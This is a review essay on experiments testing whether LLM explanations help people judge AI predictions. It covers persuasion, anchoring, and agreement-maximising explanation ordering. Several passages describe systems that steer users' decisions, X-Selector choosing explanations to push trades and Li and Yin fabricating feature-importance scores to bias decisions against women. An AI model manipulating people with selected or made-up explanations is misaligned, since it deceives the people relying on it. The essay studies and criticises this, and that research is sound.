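If explanations work by persuading, more persuasive ones should have a larger effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half judged from a table of facts whether someone in an old American census earned more than a certain amount. The other half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about seven times in ten. Some got no explanation, and the rest read one that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

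Marusich and colleagues preregistered the predictions that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the model more and get fewer answers right. Neither happened. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = .44). People followed the model more often when they had an explanation, but the increase was significant only for the neutral style (p = .03). It was close to significant for the mildly persuasive style and weaker for the extreme style, perhaps because people found the exaggeration off-putting.

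Relying more on a model that is usually right should improve accuracy, unless too much of the extra reliance is on its wrong predictions, which seems to have happened. In an exploratory analysis, people with explanations followed wrong predictions more often than people without, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though the timer started only after the whole text had appeared.

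These tasks gave explanations very little to work with. GPT-4o saw the same table as the reader, so its explanation could only point to facts already on the screen. It might mention that a student studies for five to ten hours a week and has never failed a class. Both facts are true whether or not this particular student passed, and no amount of careful reading would reveal a mistake. An LSAT question is different, because the answer follows from the text and a reader can find the step that fails. (How far the effort of checking drives over-reliance is a separate matter.)

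This experiment had 80 people for each style, which makes it much larger than either of Cohen and colleagues' comparisons. It also gave people feedback after every decision, which should have helped them learn when to doubt the model. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer ones and found them similar in the respects they measured. They do not expect repeating the experiment to change the pattern much.

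### Showing the evidence without the answer

An explanation usually comes with the answer it supports, and both can lead a reader to the same conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, separated their effects. Participants judged whether single sentences from a chatbot's replies were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Ten groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of this output or none of it.

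The main results come from 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right on 60.5% of them, while people without help were right on about 69%. Only the format that showed search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, significantly improved on people's unaided accuracy (73.3%, p = .023). People who saw this format scored 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. They scored 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 61.5%, so the quotations did no detectable harm.

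Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than they would have alone, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A wrong verdict shown without the reasoning did not significantly reduce accuracy. These results suggest that an explanation makes people more likely to follow the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong, and that the useful part of the explanation was the evidence from outside the sentence.

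Jain and colleagues tested nine formats, and with that many comparisons, one result at p = .023 is not strong evidence. In a follow-up with 264 people, the same quotations seemed to help again when the assistant decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, against 89.3% with people who had no help. But the ratings without help came from an earlier round, and raters from the same pool got much better with practice during the research, so practice may account for some of that gain.

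Hiding the model's answer can also remove its benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* included a condition in which people answered smaller parts of each question and never saw the model's answer to the whole. The paper describes this condition as less prone to over-reliance, because people did not gain more on questions the model had right than on those it had wrong. But on the questions the model had right, they scored 25 points lower than people who saw its top two answers, and about 8 points lower than people who had no help.

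*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) found that people who saw evidence first while practising were later no better at judging claims for themselves than people who saw the AI's answer first. An improvement might still have made it worth showing evidence first. In the experiment, 552 American adults practised checking health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, some saw the evidence first, and others practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without the AI, and the evidence-first group may have done worse than the answer-first group (an odds ratio of 0.79, p = .052). The AI's answers were always correct during practice, so the experiment can't show whether seeing evidence first protects people from wrong ones.

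### Deciding before seeing the advice

Many designers have hoped to protect people's judgement by asking them to commit to an answer before the model's appears. The reasoning rests on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one encounters first. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a clear case of it among 278 people who rated products on Amazon after reading an AI summary and customer reviews. The summary swayed them more when it came before the reviews than after. If people's own first answer works in the same way, advice that comes later should have less influence on them. (Opinions about a dog leash have no right answer, so this says nothing about accuracy.)

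Older experiments gave some support to the idea that people rely less on an AI when they decide first. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when they had to decide first than when they saw the answer and its explanation from the start. In 2022 Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI.

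*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The study analysed the decisions of 298 people who imagined working in a university's student support office. Participants saw a table of grades and background facts for each of 15 students and judged whether the student would graduate or drop out. The AI's predictions were wrong for four of the 15. Half of the participants saw the prediction straight away, and the other half answered first and could change their answer after seeing it. About half of each group also saw an explanation, which highlighted three facts that pointed towards the predicted outcome.

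With or without explanations, people who decided before seeing the AI's prediction were more likely to end up agreeing with a wrong prediction than people who saw the prediction at once (odds about 1.6 times as high, p = .001). Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance. They raised reported trust among people who decided first and slightly lowered it among the others.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to a second opinion. Participants switched in about 35% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, even though they had no stake in the outcome and boredom might have led them to save effort by keeping their first answer, which would have lowered over-reliance. Their accuracy rose from 67% before the advice to close to the AI's own 73%.

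*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time. Kokje and colleagues tried three ways of holding the help back and concluded that doing so can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance.

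In the first experiment, 80 people could choose whether to ask for the advice. They asked on about a quarter of the trials and tended to follow the advice they got. When they didn't ask, they made fewer mistakes on the pairs the model got wrong but more on the pairs it got right, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the model's verdict and could ask for its similarity score for the two faces. This is the closest Kokje and colleagues come to an explanation after the answer. Participants asked for the score only 13% of the time, and when they did, they were less likely to follow the verdict. The researchers think people asked when they already had doubts. The scores did not improve accuracy, whether people asked for them or saw them automatically.

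The last experiment is the closest to Spillner and colleagues' procedure. Its 86 participants either saw the advice at once or decided first and then saw the advice only if it contradicted their decision. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all decisions.

| Error | Advice at once | Decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Going against a right prediction | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepting wrong advice on screen | 2.12% | 0.90% |
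| Making the model's mistake unaided, so that no advice appeared | – | 1.92% |
| Total | 7.70% | 6.83% |

When the third row is included, deciding first raised final agreement with wrong predictions from 2.12% to 2.82% of all decisions. The first two rows alone show less under-reliance and less over-reliance when people decided first. The third row is needed because the 2.12% for people who saw the advice at once includes cases in which they would have made the same mistake alone. The model was wrong on 7.5% of the pairs, so people went along with 28% of its mistakes when they saw the advice at once and 38% when they decided first. Spillner and colleagues also count every final agreement with a wrong prediction as over-reliance, and by that measure the two experiments agree.

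A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the model is wrong. Someone who decides first can end up agreeing with it in two ways, by making the same mistake alone (with probability m) or by getting it right and then switching (with probability s). Their chance of agreeing with the wrong answer in the end is

$$m+(1-m)\,s$$

In the face-matching experiment, m was 26% and s was 16%, which gives the 38%. People who saw the wrong advice from the start accepted it 28% of the time, only slightly more often than they would have made the mistake on their own. Deciding first therefore had little anchoring to remove, and the second look gave people another chance to abandon a right answer. Deciding first should help only when seeing the advice from the start pulls people far from their own judgement. That may have happened in the 2021 experiment, where the comparison group saw an answer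 and an explanation together.

The two 2026 tasks differ in other ways too. People can check advice about a pair of photographs by looking at them, and they did this well, switching to right advice 59% of the time and to wrong advice only 16%. With a table of grades, the outcome stays uncertain however long they study it. Kokje and colleagues also promised a bonus to the top tenth of performers, whereas Spillner and colleagues paid everyone the same. Both experiments included few wrong predictions, four per person in one and three per person in each condition of the other, so the estimated effect sizes are rough.

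Professionals might make better use of explanations. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight experienced sleep scorers to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. The scorers saw the AI's suggestions either from the start or as a check on their own finished work, with or without explanations. When the AI was used as a check, explanations improved the median score for finding individual awakenings by about 30%. Most scorers still preferred to have the AI from the start, which was also faster.

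That is the largest benefit seen with an explanation in any of the experiments on timing, but the explanation may not have caused it. Each combination of timing and format used a different patient's recording, which was the same for all eight scorers. The AI scored 0.85 on the recording that Kraft and colleagues used for checks with explanations and between 0.74 and 0.80 on the other three, on a scale that penalises missed awakenings more than false alarms.

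### Which tasks suit explanations

An explanation seems most likely to help when the reader can check it against something. Readers can do this with the LSAT questions, because the premises are on the page, and with the quotations in Jain and colleagues' experiment, which they can compare with the sentence. In the income and school predictions, and in Spillner and colleagues' student records, a reader could confirm every fact in the explanation and still not know whether the prediction was right. Explanations did not detectably improve people's decisions in any of these prediction tasks.

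It probably also helps if the explanation addresses the answers the model rejected or gives the reader new information. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal problems and not visual ones. They may be right, but their experiments can't separate this from the other possible reasons. Separating them would require using the same model for both tasks and varying whether it explained one option or all of them.

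None of these findings is firm. The best result for explanations comes from 20 people answering ten questions, and their error recovery depends on how they handled four particular mistakes. The evidence that explanations leave accuracy unchanged when readers can't check them is stronger, because Marusich and colleagues used a much larger sample and two tasks. The evidence that the answer itself helps is stronger still, since on the puzzles the answer more than doubled people's accuracy without any explanation.

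How much an explanation helps depends on the reader's skill as well as the task. Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of raters after they had more practice at checking facts. Without help, individual raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On sentences where the assistant had low confidence, the quotations that had helped before no longer made a detectable difference. The full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate than having no help.

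## Are several explanations of one prediction better than one?

When one explanation doesn't help, a different kind might. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, argues that no single form of explanation is enough for every task. Highlighted words point to evidence in the input, a written rationale connects that evidence into an argument, and a reasoning trace sets out intermediate steps. These differences are a good reason to make several kinds available, but not necessarily to show one person all of them for the same prediction.

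In one of the older experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants judged the sentiment of reviews. Some saw an explanation for the label the model predicted, some saw explanations for both labels, and some saw a format that switched between these two from case to case. None of the formats made much difference to accuracy, because the explanations contained little information that people weren't already using.

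A more ambitious approach is to learn which kinds of explanation work for each person and show those first.

### How Ardent chooses what to show

Ardent is the system that Chan and colleagues built for their experiment with blurry photographs. It leaves the underlying model alone and only decides the order in which the explanations appear:

1. The person looks at the photograph and gives an answer.
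2. The screen shows the model's answer.
3. If the two answers differ, Ardent shows the explanation that it estimates will do most to convince this person.
4. The person either asks for the next explanation or ends the exchange with a final answer.
5. Ardent updates its estimates using that final answer.

Ardent never collects people's ratings of an explanation or their beliefs halfway through. Chan and colleagues wanted to learn from what changes people's decisions, which may differ from what people say they find clear. Learning is harder without this feedback, because if someone views three explanations and then changes their answer, the final answer doesn't show which one persuaded them.

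To work backwards from the final answer, Ardent assumes that people follow the odds rule, with a separate factor for each explanation. Let b(a) be the person's belief that answer a is right, and let q(e, x, a) be how strongly explanation e of photograph x supports that answer in the person's eyes. The update that Chan and colleagues print for the t-th explanation is

$$b_{\text{new}}(a)\ \propto\ t\times q(e,x,a)\times b(a)$$

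where ∝ means that the beliefs are then rescaled to add up to 1. The factor t makes it look as if later explanations count for more, but it has no effect. It is the same for every answer, so it cancels in the rescaling. Suppose someone gives "cat" 70% and "frog" 30%, and the third explanation has a q of 1 for "cat" and 2 for "frog". With the factor of 3, the unscaled beliefs are 2.1 and 1.8. Without it, they are 0.7 and 0.6. Both pairs rescale to 54% and 46%.

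In this model, the order of the explanations matters only because people stop early. For someone who views all five, the product is the same in any order.

At the start q is unknown, so Ardent keeps many weighted guesses about it, a technique called a particle filter. One guess might be that similar examples sway this person and highlighted pixels don't. Each time the person gives a final answer, Ardent calculates how likely that answer was under each guess and updates the weights. If the answer had an 80% chance under one guess and a 30% chance under another, the ratio of the first guess's weight to the second's is multiplied by 8/3. Ardent then drops most of the low-weight guesses and makes slightly altered copies of the high-weight ones.

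Ardent chooses an order by picking one guess at random, favouring those with more weight, and acting as if it were true. This is Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against using those that already work. The order varies a lot early on, when the weights are spread out, and settles down once most of the weight is on similar guesses.

### What happened with 32 volunteers

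Chan and colleagues used five explanation methods. Two marked important pixels, two showed similar images, and one was a counterfactual, so they offered less variety than five unrelated methods would. The volunteers were randomly assigned to three groups. One group saw explanations in Ardent's order, and another saw them in random order. People in the third group picked a favourite kind at the start and saw only that kind.

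| Who decided | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (first answers of all 32) | 72.5% | ±6.2 |
| Model alone | 50.0% | – |
| People with their favourite explanation only | 75.7% | ±4.0 |
| People with up to five, in random order | 76.1% | ±3.8 |
| People with up to five, in Ardent's order | 83.4% | ±5.0 |

The third and fourth rows, which compare one explanation with several, differ by less than half a point, so having more explanations available made no visible difference by itself. The gain appeared only with Ardent's order, and people in that group viewed 31.4% fewer explanations than people who saw them in random order.

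The size of the gain from ordering is uncertain. If the groups were equal in size, each had only ten or eleven people. Chan and colleagues report that the differences were significant at p < 0.01, but the intervals in the table imply a p of about 0.02 for Ardent's order against random order. They also report first answers only for all 32 people together, so the Ardent group may already have been better at recognising blurry animals. If the ±6.2 reflects variation between people, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points. Two groups of this size could then easily start seven points apart by chance, which is the gap between Ardent's order and random order.

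The choice of images also limits the result. Chan and colleagues picked 70 hard photographs from a test set of 10,000 to get more disagreements. People find most of the full set easy, and modern networks do far better than 50% on it. Using hard images makes sense for testing Ardent, but we can learn little from it about how often Ardent would help in ordinary use.

### Why did accuracy rise when the goal was agreement?

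Ardent's objective is to maximise how often people end up with the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. Chan and colleagues criticise commercial recommender systems for trying to convince people to pick the option the model recommends, an approach that makes sense only if the model is better than the person. Their own objective has the same flaw, and in their experiment the model was much worse than the people.

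Simply following the model more often should have lowered accuracy, because people were right on 72.5% of the images at first and the model on 50%. The share of images that only the person got right was therefore 22.5 percentage points larger than the share that only the model got right. If people's errors and the model's were unrelated, those shares were about 36% and 14%. To gain 10.9 points, people would then have had to accept at least 79% of the model's good corrections, even if they never accepted a bad one. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people accepted 34% of good corrections and 20% of bad ones. At those rates, accuracy here would have fallen by 2.6 points.

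Either the volunteers were unusually good at telling right advice from wrong, or some of the gain had another cause. The Ardent group may have been more accurate to begin with. People may also have switched to a correct answer that neither they nor the model had given, perhaps after looking at the picture longer.

If the volunteers were that discerning, it may be because some of the explanations were easy to check. When the model predicts "frog" and the explanation is the frog picture it rates as most similar, a person can see whether the two pictures look alike. For one volunteer whose results Chan and colleagues plot, Ardent soon settled on similar examples. Agreement is a useful signal when people agree mainly with good advice, because the explanations that produce the most agreement are then the ones that help people tell when the model is right.

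With less discerning people, the same objective favours the wrong explanations. In this invented example, the person and the model disagree, and each is right half of the time:

| | Similar example | Confident rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Person switches when the model is right | 60% | 80% |
| Person switches when the model is wrong | 20% | 70% |
| Final agreement with the model | 40% | 75% |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 55% |

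Ardent would learn to show the rationale first, although the similar example leads to better decisions.

Chan and colleagues also tested Ardent in a simulation where this problem could not arise. The simulated doctor was unsure only about patients who needed treatment, and the one explanation that could sway the doctor always argued for treatment, so it could only lead the doctor to the right decision. Ardent raised accuracy on these patients from 75% to 95%, which shows that the learning method works but not that maximising agreement is safe.

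The volunteers' results could still show whether Ardent raised relative AI reliance without lowering relative self-reliance, or raised one while lowering the other. This would require splitting each group's decisions by whether the model was right.

### Choosing explanations to steer people

Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, used a stock-trading game to test X-Selector, a system whose stated purpose is to steer users' decisions. Each player started with three million yen and traded one company's shares for 60 simulated days. Every day the player looked at the price chart, placed an order, saw an AI's prediction, and could then change the order. The prediction gave the probabilities that the price would rise, stay about level or fall.

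Nine explanations were available each day. Each of the three outcomes had a heatmap of the chart and two sentences of justification written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

Before testing X-Selector, Fukuchi and Yamada compared four fixed conditions: no AI, the prediction alone, the prediction with the three explanations of the most likely outcome, and the prediction with all nine explanations. They ran the game on two periods of the company's price history. The AI predicted the right outcome 75% of the time in one period and 33.3% of the time, the same as guessing, in the other.

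When the AI was accurate, players who saw explanations of the most likely outcome earned the most, and those who saw all nine explanations did slightly worse than those who saw only the prediction. When the AI was no better than chance, players who saw all nine did best, followed by those who saw explanations of the most likely outcome.

This fits what Palod and colleagues found with arguments for and against an answer. Explanations of a single outcome push people towards it, and explaining every outcome weakens that push. The push helps when the prediction is good and hurts when it is bad. But the groups differed in both the number of explanations they saw and the number of outcomes explained (one or three), so the experiment can't show that the number of explanations mattered. Nine explanations of a rising price might have strengthened the push instead.

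The effect of the AI's accuracy is also uncertain, because each level of accuracy came from a single stretch of one company's prices, and the stretches will have differed in other ways, such as how sharply prices moved. Fukuchi and Yamada show the groups' average earnings with error bands but don't report significance tests. Of the 291 people who started trading, 242 finished.

X-Selector chooses among the 512 possible combinations of the nine explanations. A neural network, trained on earlier players' decisions, predicts the order a player would place after seeing each combination. Another program, trained to make money from the AI's predictions, calculates a recommended order that players never see. X-Selector then shows the combination that should bring the player's order closest to the recommended one.

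With the accurate AI, the 39 players' orders followed the hidden recommendation more closely than orders in the earlier groups did. These players also ended up with more money than those who had seen all nine explanations or only those for the most likely outcome. They were behind until day 16, when the price dropped steeply. X-Selector then showed explanations for a level price as well as a falling one, which may have encouraged people to sell.

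When the AI was no more accurate than chance, the 35 players' orders did not follow the recommendation any more closely than those of people who had seen all nine explanations, and the players earned less. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that people noticed the AI was unreliable and stopped following its recommendations. That protected them from being steered but did not make them trade well. How closely players followed the recommendation was almost unrelated to how much money they ended up with (r = 0.048).

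Even the good result may not be due to the explanations. The hidden recommendation sometimes differed from what the displayed probabilities suggested, so X-Selector's choice of what to show gave players a second source of advice. X-Selector had also learned from how earlier players behaved on the same 60 days, whereas a real trader's assistant would have to predict people's reactions to days nobody had traded yet.

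Steering people can involve making up explanations as well as choosing among genuine ones. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained a model of how people respond to feature-importance scores, then adjusted the scores to push people towards chosen decisions. They started from random numbers, without using the AI that the scores supposedly explained, and required only that the scores add up in favour of the AI's recommendation.

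Explanations that Li and Yin designed to improve decisions raised people's performance in most of their four tasks. Those designed to bias people, for example toward predicting high incomes for men and low ones for women, made decisions significantly less fair. People generally didn't notice anything odd about either kind. Ardent is safer in this respect because Chan and colleagues restricted it to established explanation methods, but whoever chooses the order of the explanations still has some of the same influence.

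### Rewarding right decisions instead

A system can avoid the problem with agreement by learning from whether people were right. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, Modiste. For each question, Modiste either leaves the person alone or shows some form of help, such as a model's answer or the votes of several human experts. It then compares the person's decision with the correct answer and updates its estimate of how often that person goes wrong with each option on similar questions. Unlike Ardent, it can learn that a person does best without help on some questions. Someone who is good at biology but weak at mathematics might see a language model's answer only for the mathematics questions.

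However, it needs the correct answer soon after each decision. A quiz can supply that, but a doctor may not learn the true diagnosis for weeks, if at all. Ardent needs only the decision, which is always available.

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) got round this by collecting the correct answers in advance. In their main task, people judged whether a short post came from a human or an AI. Each post came with a few hints of the form "Look for…" but no verdict. They first gathered about 21,000 decisions and trained a simulator to predict how people would judge a post given particular hints. They then trained Qwen 3.6, an open language model, to write hints that made the simulated people choose correctly.

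The result was tested on 1,277 new participants. People who saw only the post got 50.2% right, no better than chance. With hints from the new method, they got 63.8% right. With the five other kinds of hint, including those from a model trained on nearly 19,000 judgements of which explanation people preferred, they got at most 55.2% right. A second task, guessing an American politician's party from a speech, produced a similar gain, from 50.7% to 61.7%.

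Preferences were a poor guide in both this experiment and Ardent's, where people who chose their favourite kind of explanation did no better than people who got a random order. Shu and colleagues' evidence is much stronger because their sample was far larger and their reward depended on the correct answer.

Their method may still work largely by persuasion. When an AI had written the post, 81.4% of its hints pointed to features that suggest AI authorship, compared with fewer than 40% of the hints from any other method. A reader could get many posts right just by noticing which answer the hints favored. Such hints help when the model classifies the post correctly, but they may not help people notice its mistakes.

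### Advice from several AIs

Several explanations of one prediction come from the same model and rely on much of the same evidence. Separate models can make different mistakes, so advice from a second model may add more than a second explanation from the first.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person judged 50 cases of one of three types: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. People answered first, saw each AI's prediction and explanation in turn, then answered again. To check that people were reading, the researchers asked them after each explanation which facts it had included.

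The AIs were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o turned the three facts that most influenced each tree into a short written explanation.

Three AIs were better than one in two of the tasks. On income, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% (p = .012), and on dating, the median rose from 64% to 68% (p = .002). The difference on reoffending was not significant. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

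If the advisers' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the advisers were all trees that learned from the same 500 cases, so they will have shared many errors. Tsuchiya and Baba take the lack of further improvement with five advisers as one sign that people were conforming to the group rather than counting votes. Shared errors could also explain it, because a majority of five similar trees may be hardly more accurate than a majority of three.

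How much the AIs on a panel agreed had a much larger effect than how many there were. This table covers the three-AI panels and the cases where the person's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Panel | Followed a right majority | Followed a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Two to one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
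| Reoffending | Two to one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Two to one | 37% | 35% |

Unanimity made people much more willing to switch, but it didn't make them clearly better at telling right advice from wrong. On reoffending and dating, they followed unanimous panels slightly more often when the panel was wrong. (Each person saw few wrong unanimous panels, so those rates are rough.)

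Giving unanimous panels more weight was still reasonable, because they were right more often. People over-relied on them in individual cases, following them when they were wrong, but overall accuracy was higher. People in the five-AI groups also became more accurate when the panel split four to one, but not when it split three to two. After a three-to-two split, their confidence fell in the income and reoffending tasks. Some participants in the multi-AI groups wrote that disagreement had confused them.

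Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because, they argue, a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. When one of five AIs dissented, people were less likely to change their answers in the reoffending and dating tasks. But a split panel is weaker evidence than a unanimous one, so people should have changed their answers less often even without social pressure. An experiment would need to compare unanimous and split panels that were equally accurate to separate social pressure from sensible caution.

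In a follow-up with 88 more people, the researchers gave the three AIs faces, names and a conversational style. These changes made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance, which suggests that ordinary social cues matter less than agreement.

Groups of people also respond to agreement among AIs. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AIs. They switched more readily to an answer the AIs shared. Under-reliance fell substantially when the AIs agreed and rose when they disagreed.

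### One AI's advice in parts

An AI that reads several kinds of input can also show its conclusion from each. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two.

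Unlike the panel experiment, this one was designed so that the combined verdict was right for 75% of the cars whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the combined verdict was correct.

People still treated agreement as evidence. When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them led people to follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) and wrong advice more often (75.0%, up from 62.5%). People did not get better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ went from about 0.23 to 0.17). When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. People rejected wrong advice 46.2% of the time without seeing the conflict and 46.7% when they could see it.

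Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that the separate verdicts would help most when they conflicted, because people would see a reason for doubt. Participants may not have known how to interpret the conflict. The screen didn't show whether it made the combined verdict less reliable, and they got no feedback to learn from. Conflict didn't make the combined verdict less reliable in this experiment, so ignoring it was not a mistake.

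Treating agreement as proof was a mistake here, but an understandable one, because outside the laboratory sources that agree usually are more reliable. People may have taken the two verdicts for independent confirmation, although both came from the same language model. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, people made the same kind of error that Enke and Zimmermann found with overlapping numerical estimates.

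People who saw both the separate verdicts and written explanations were the most accurate, at 66.9%, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the combined verdict. Most of this gain came from following the AI more often. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have scored 75%.

### When more becomes too much

In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), people saw either one AI-run analysis of a question or several that had made different analytical choices. People who saw one analysis moved their estimates towards its extreme result, while those who saw several gave the extremes less weight and ended up closer to the middle of the range. However, more explanations take more effort to read and compare.

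Going from three analyses to nine moved people's estimates further in the same direction, but by less than going from one to several. People with nine also found the material more complex and reported putting slightly less mental effort into understanding it. The paper suggests that a small sample of analyses may be a good compromise between understanding and effort. This matches the panel experiment, where three AIs helped and five added no further benefit. In both studies, however, people compared different results rather than several explanations of one result.

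Explanations don't always make a task more demanding. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) asked 213 people to rate how demanding a task was with and without explanations. The task involved Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials. People reported less mental demand and effort with explanations, with no significant difference between the three formats tested. Practice may explain some of the reduction, because the same people rated both phases. Each person also saw only one format, so the experiment can't show what happens when explanations accumulate.

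People who can choose how many explanations to view may keep themselves from being overloaded. In Ardent's experiment, even the volunteers who got explanations in random order viewed fewer as the session went on, although the order never improved. Chan and colleagues attribute this to fatigue.

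## Why do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

Some researchers think people over-rely on AI mostly to save effort, since checking an answer takes work and people often accept it unchecked. Others blame the explanations, because most of them contain nothing a reader could use to check the answer. People may also accept a wrong answer because they read the explanation and find it convincing, especially when their own hunch is weak.

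The effort needed to check an answer best explains why explanations reduce over-reliance in some experiments and not in others. But people sometimes accept more wrong answers with an explanation than with the answer alone. The effort of checking doesn't explain this, and persuasion is a more likely cause.

### When checking is cheap or well paid

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through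 a wall.

| Study | People | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether a highlighted path came with the answer | The path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50), with no clear effect in smaller ones |
| 2 | 340 (170 of them from study 1) | Highlighted path or written directions | Less over-reliance with the highlighted path |
| 3 | 286 (31 of them new) | How obvious the path made the AI's mistake | No over-reliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
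| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to get an explanation | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for highlighted paths than for written directions |

The first study fits the theory well. People can solve a small maze almost at a glance, so a highlighted path saves them little time. In a large maze, following the path is much quicker than searching through dead ends. But the estimates for the small and medium mazes were imprecise, so the effect in either could be as large as in the large mazes.

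The written directions ("left, up, right…") described the same kind of path as the highlighting, and a patient reader could have traced them through the maze to check them. But people who got them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the AI's answer. So an explanation that can be checked in principle doesn't necessarily make people accept fewer wrong answers.

The perfect result in the third study comes from only 15 people and about 45 wrong answers. The blue line also alerted people to errors, since it appeared only when the AI had made an illegal move. A system that could detect such moves could itself reject the path and look for another exit.

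The fourth study is the best evidence that people choose how hard to check, because the bonus changed and the explanations did not. Vasconcelos and colleagues give no formula for this choice, but a simple one shows how it might work. Let w be the chance that the AI is wrong, B the value of a right answer, k the cost of checking, and s the cost of solving the maze after finding a mistake. Accepting the answer unchecked is worth (1 − w)B on average. Checking it, and solving the maze if necessary, is worth B − k − ws. Checking therefore pays when

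$$w\,(B-s) > k$$

If w is 0.2, a 1-cent bonus justifies at most 0.2 cents' worth of checking, and a 50-cent bonus at most 10 cents' worth, even if solving the maze took no effort. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts equal about half a second and 30 seconds of work. Money was not people's only motive, because the group with the blue line rejected every wrong answer without any bonus.

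The formula also implies that people will check a more accurate AI less. If the AI were wrong just 2% of the time, the 50-cent bonus would justify only three seconds of checking. People might then reasonably check less and catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

The fifth study measured what explanations were worth to people. They repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower payment changed after each choice until it settled near the point where they had no preference. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits (about two cents) for a highlighted path than for written directions. This shows that people value explanations that save them effort, but not that they accept wrong answers to save effort.

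People often don't put in the effort outside maze tasks either. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not read every explanation in detail, although the researchers had assumed they would.

### Explanations with nothing to check

More effort helps only if the explanation gives the reader something to check. In the first version of *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that most explanations fail to improve decisions because they give the reader nothing to check.

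A highlighted path through a maze lets people check the AI's answer. They can follow the line from the entrance and look for walls. If the line reaches the exit without crossing one, the exit is right, even if the path doesn't reflect how the AI found it. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

Checking an explanation is less reliable for showing that an answer is wrong than for showing that it is right. A path that crosses a wall is invalid, but another route might lead to the same exit. This never happened in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, where a bad path always meant a wrong answer. Real explanations can be flawed even when the answer is correct, so a reader who finds a bad reason may reject a good answer.

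Feature weights describe how a model reached its prediction, but they don't give the reader a comparable way to check whether it is right. A model might predict that someone earns more than $50,000 and give most weight to a 55-hour week and a degree. Both facts could be true whether or not the prediction is right, as could the facts that GPT-4o cited in Marusich and colleagues' experiment.

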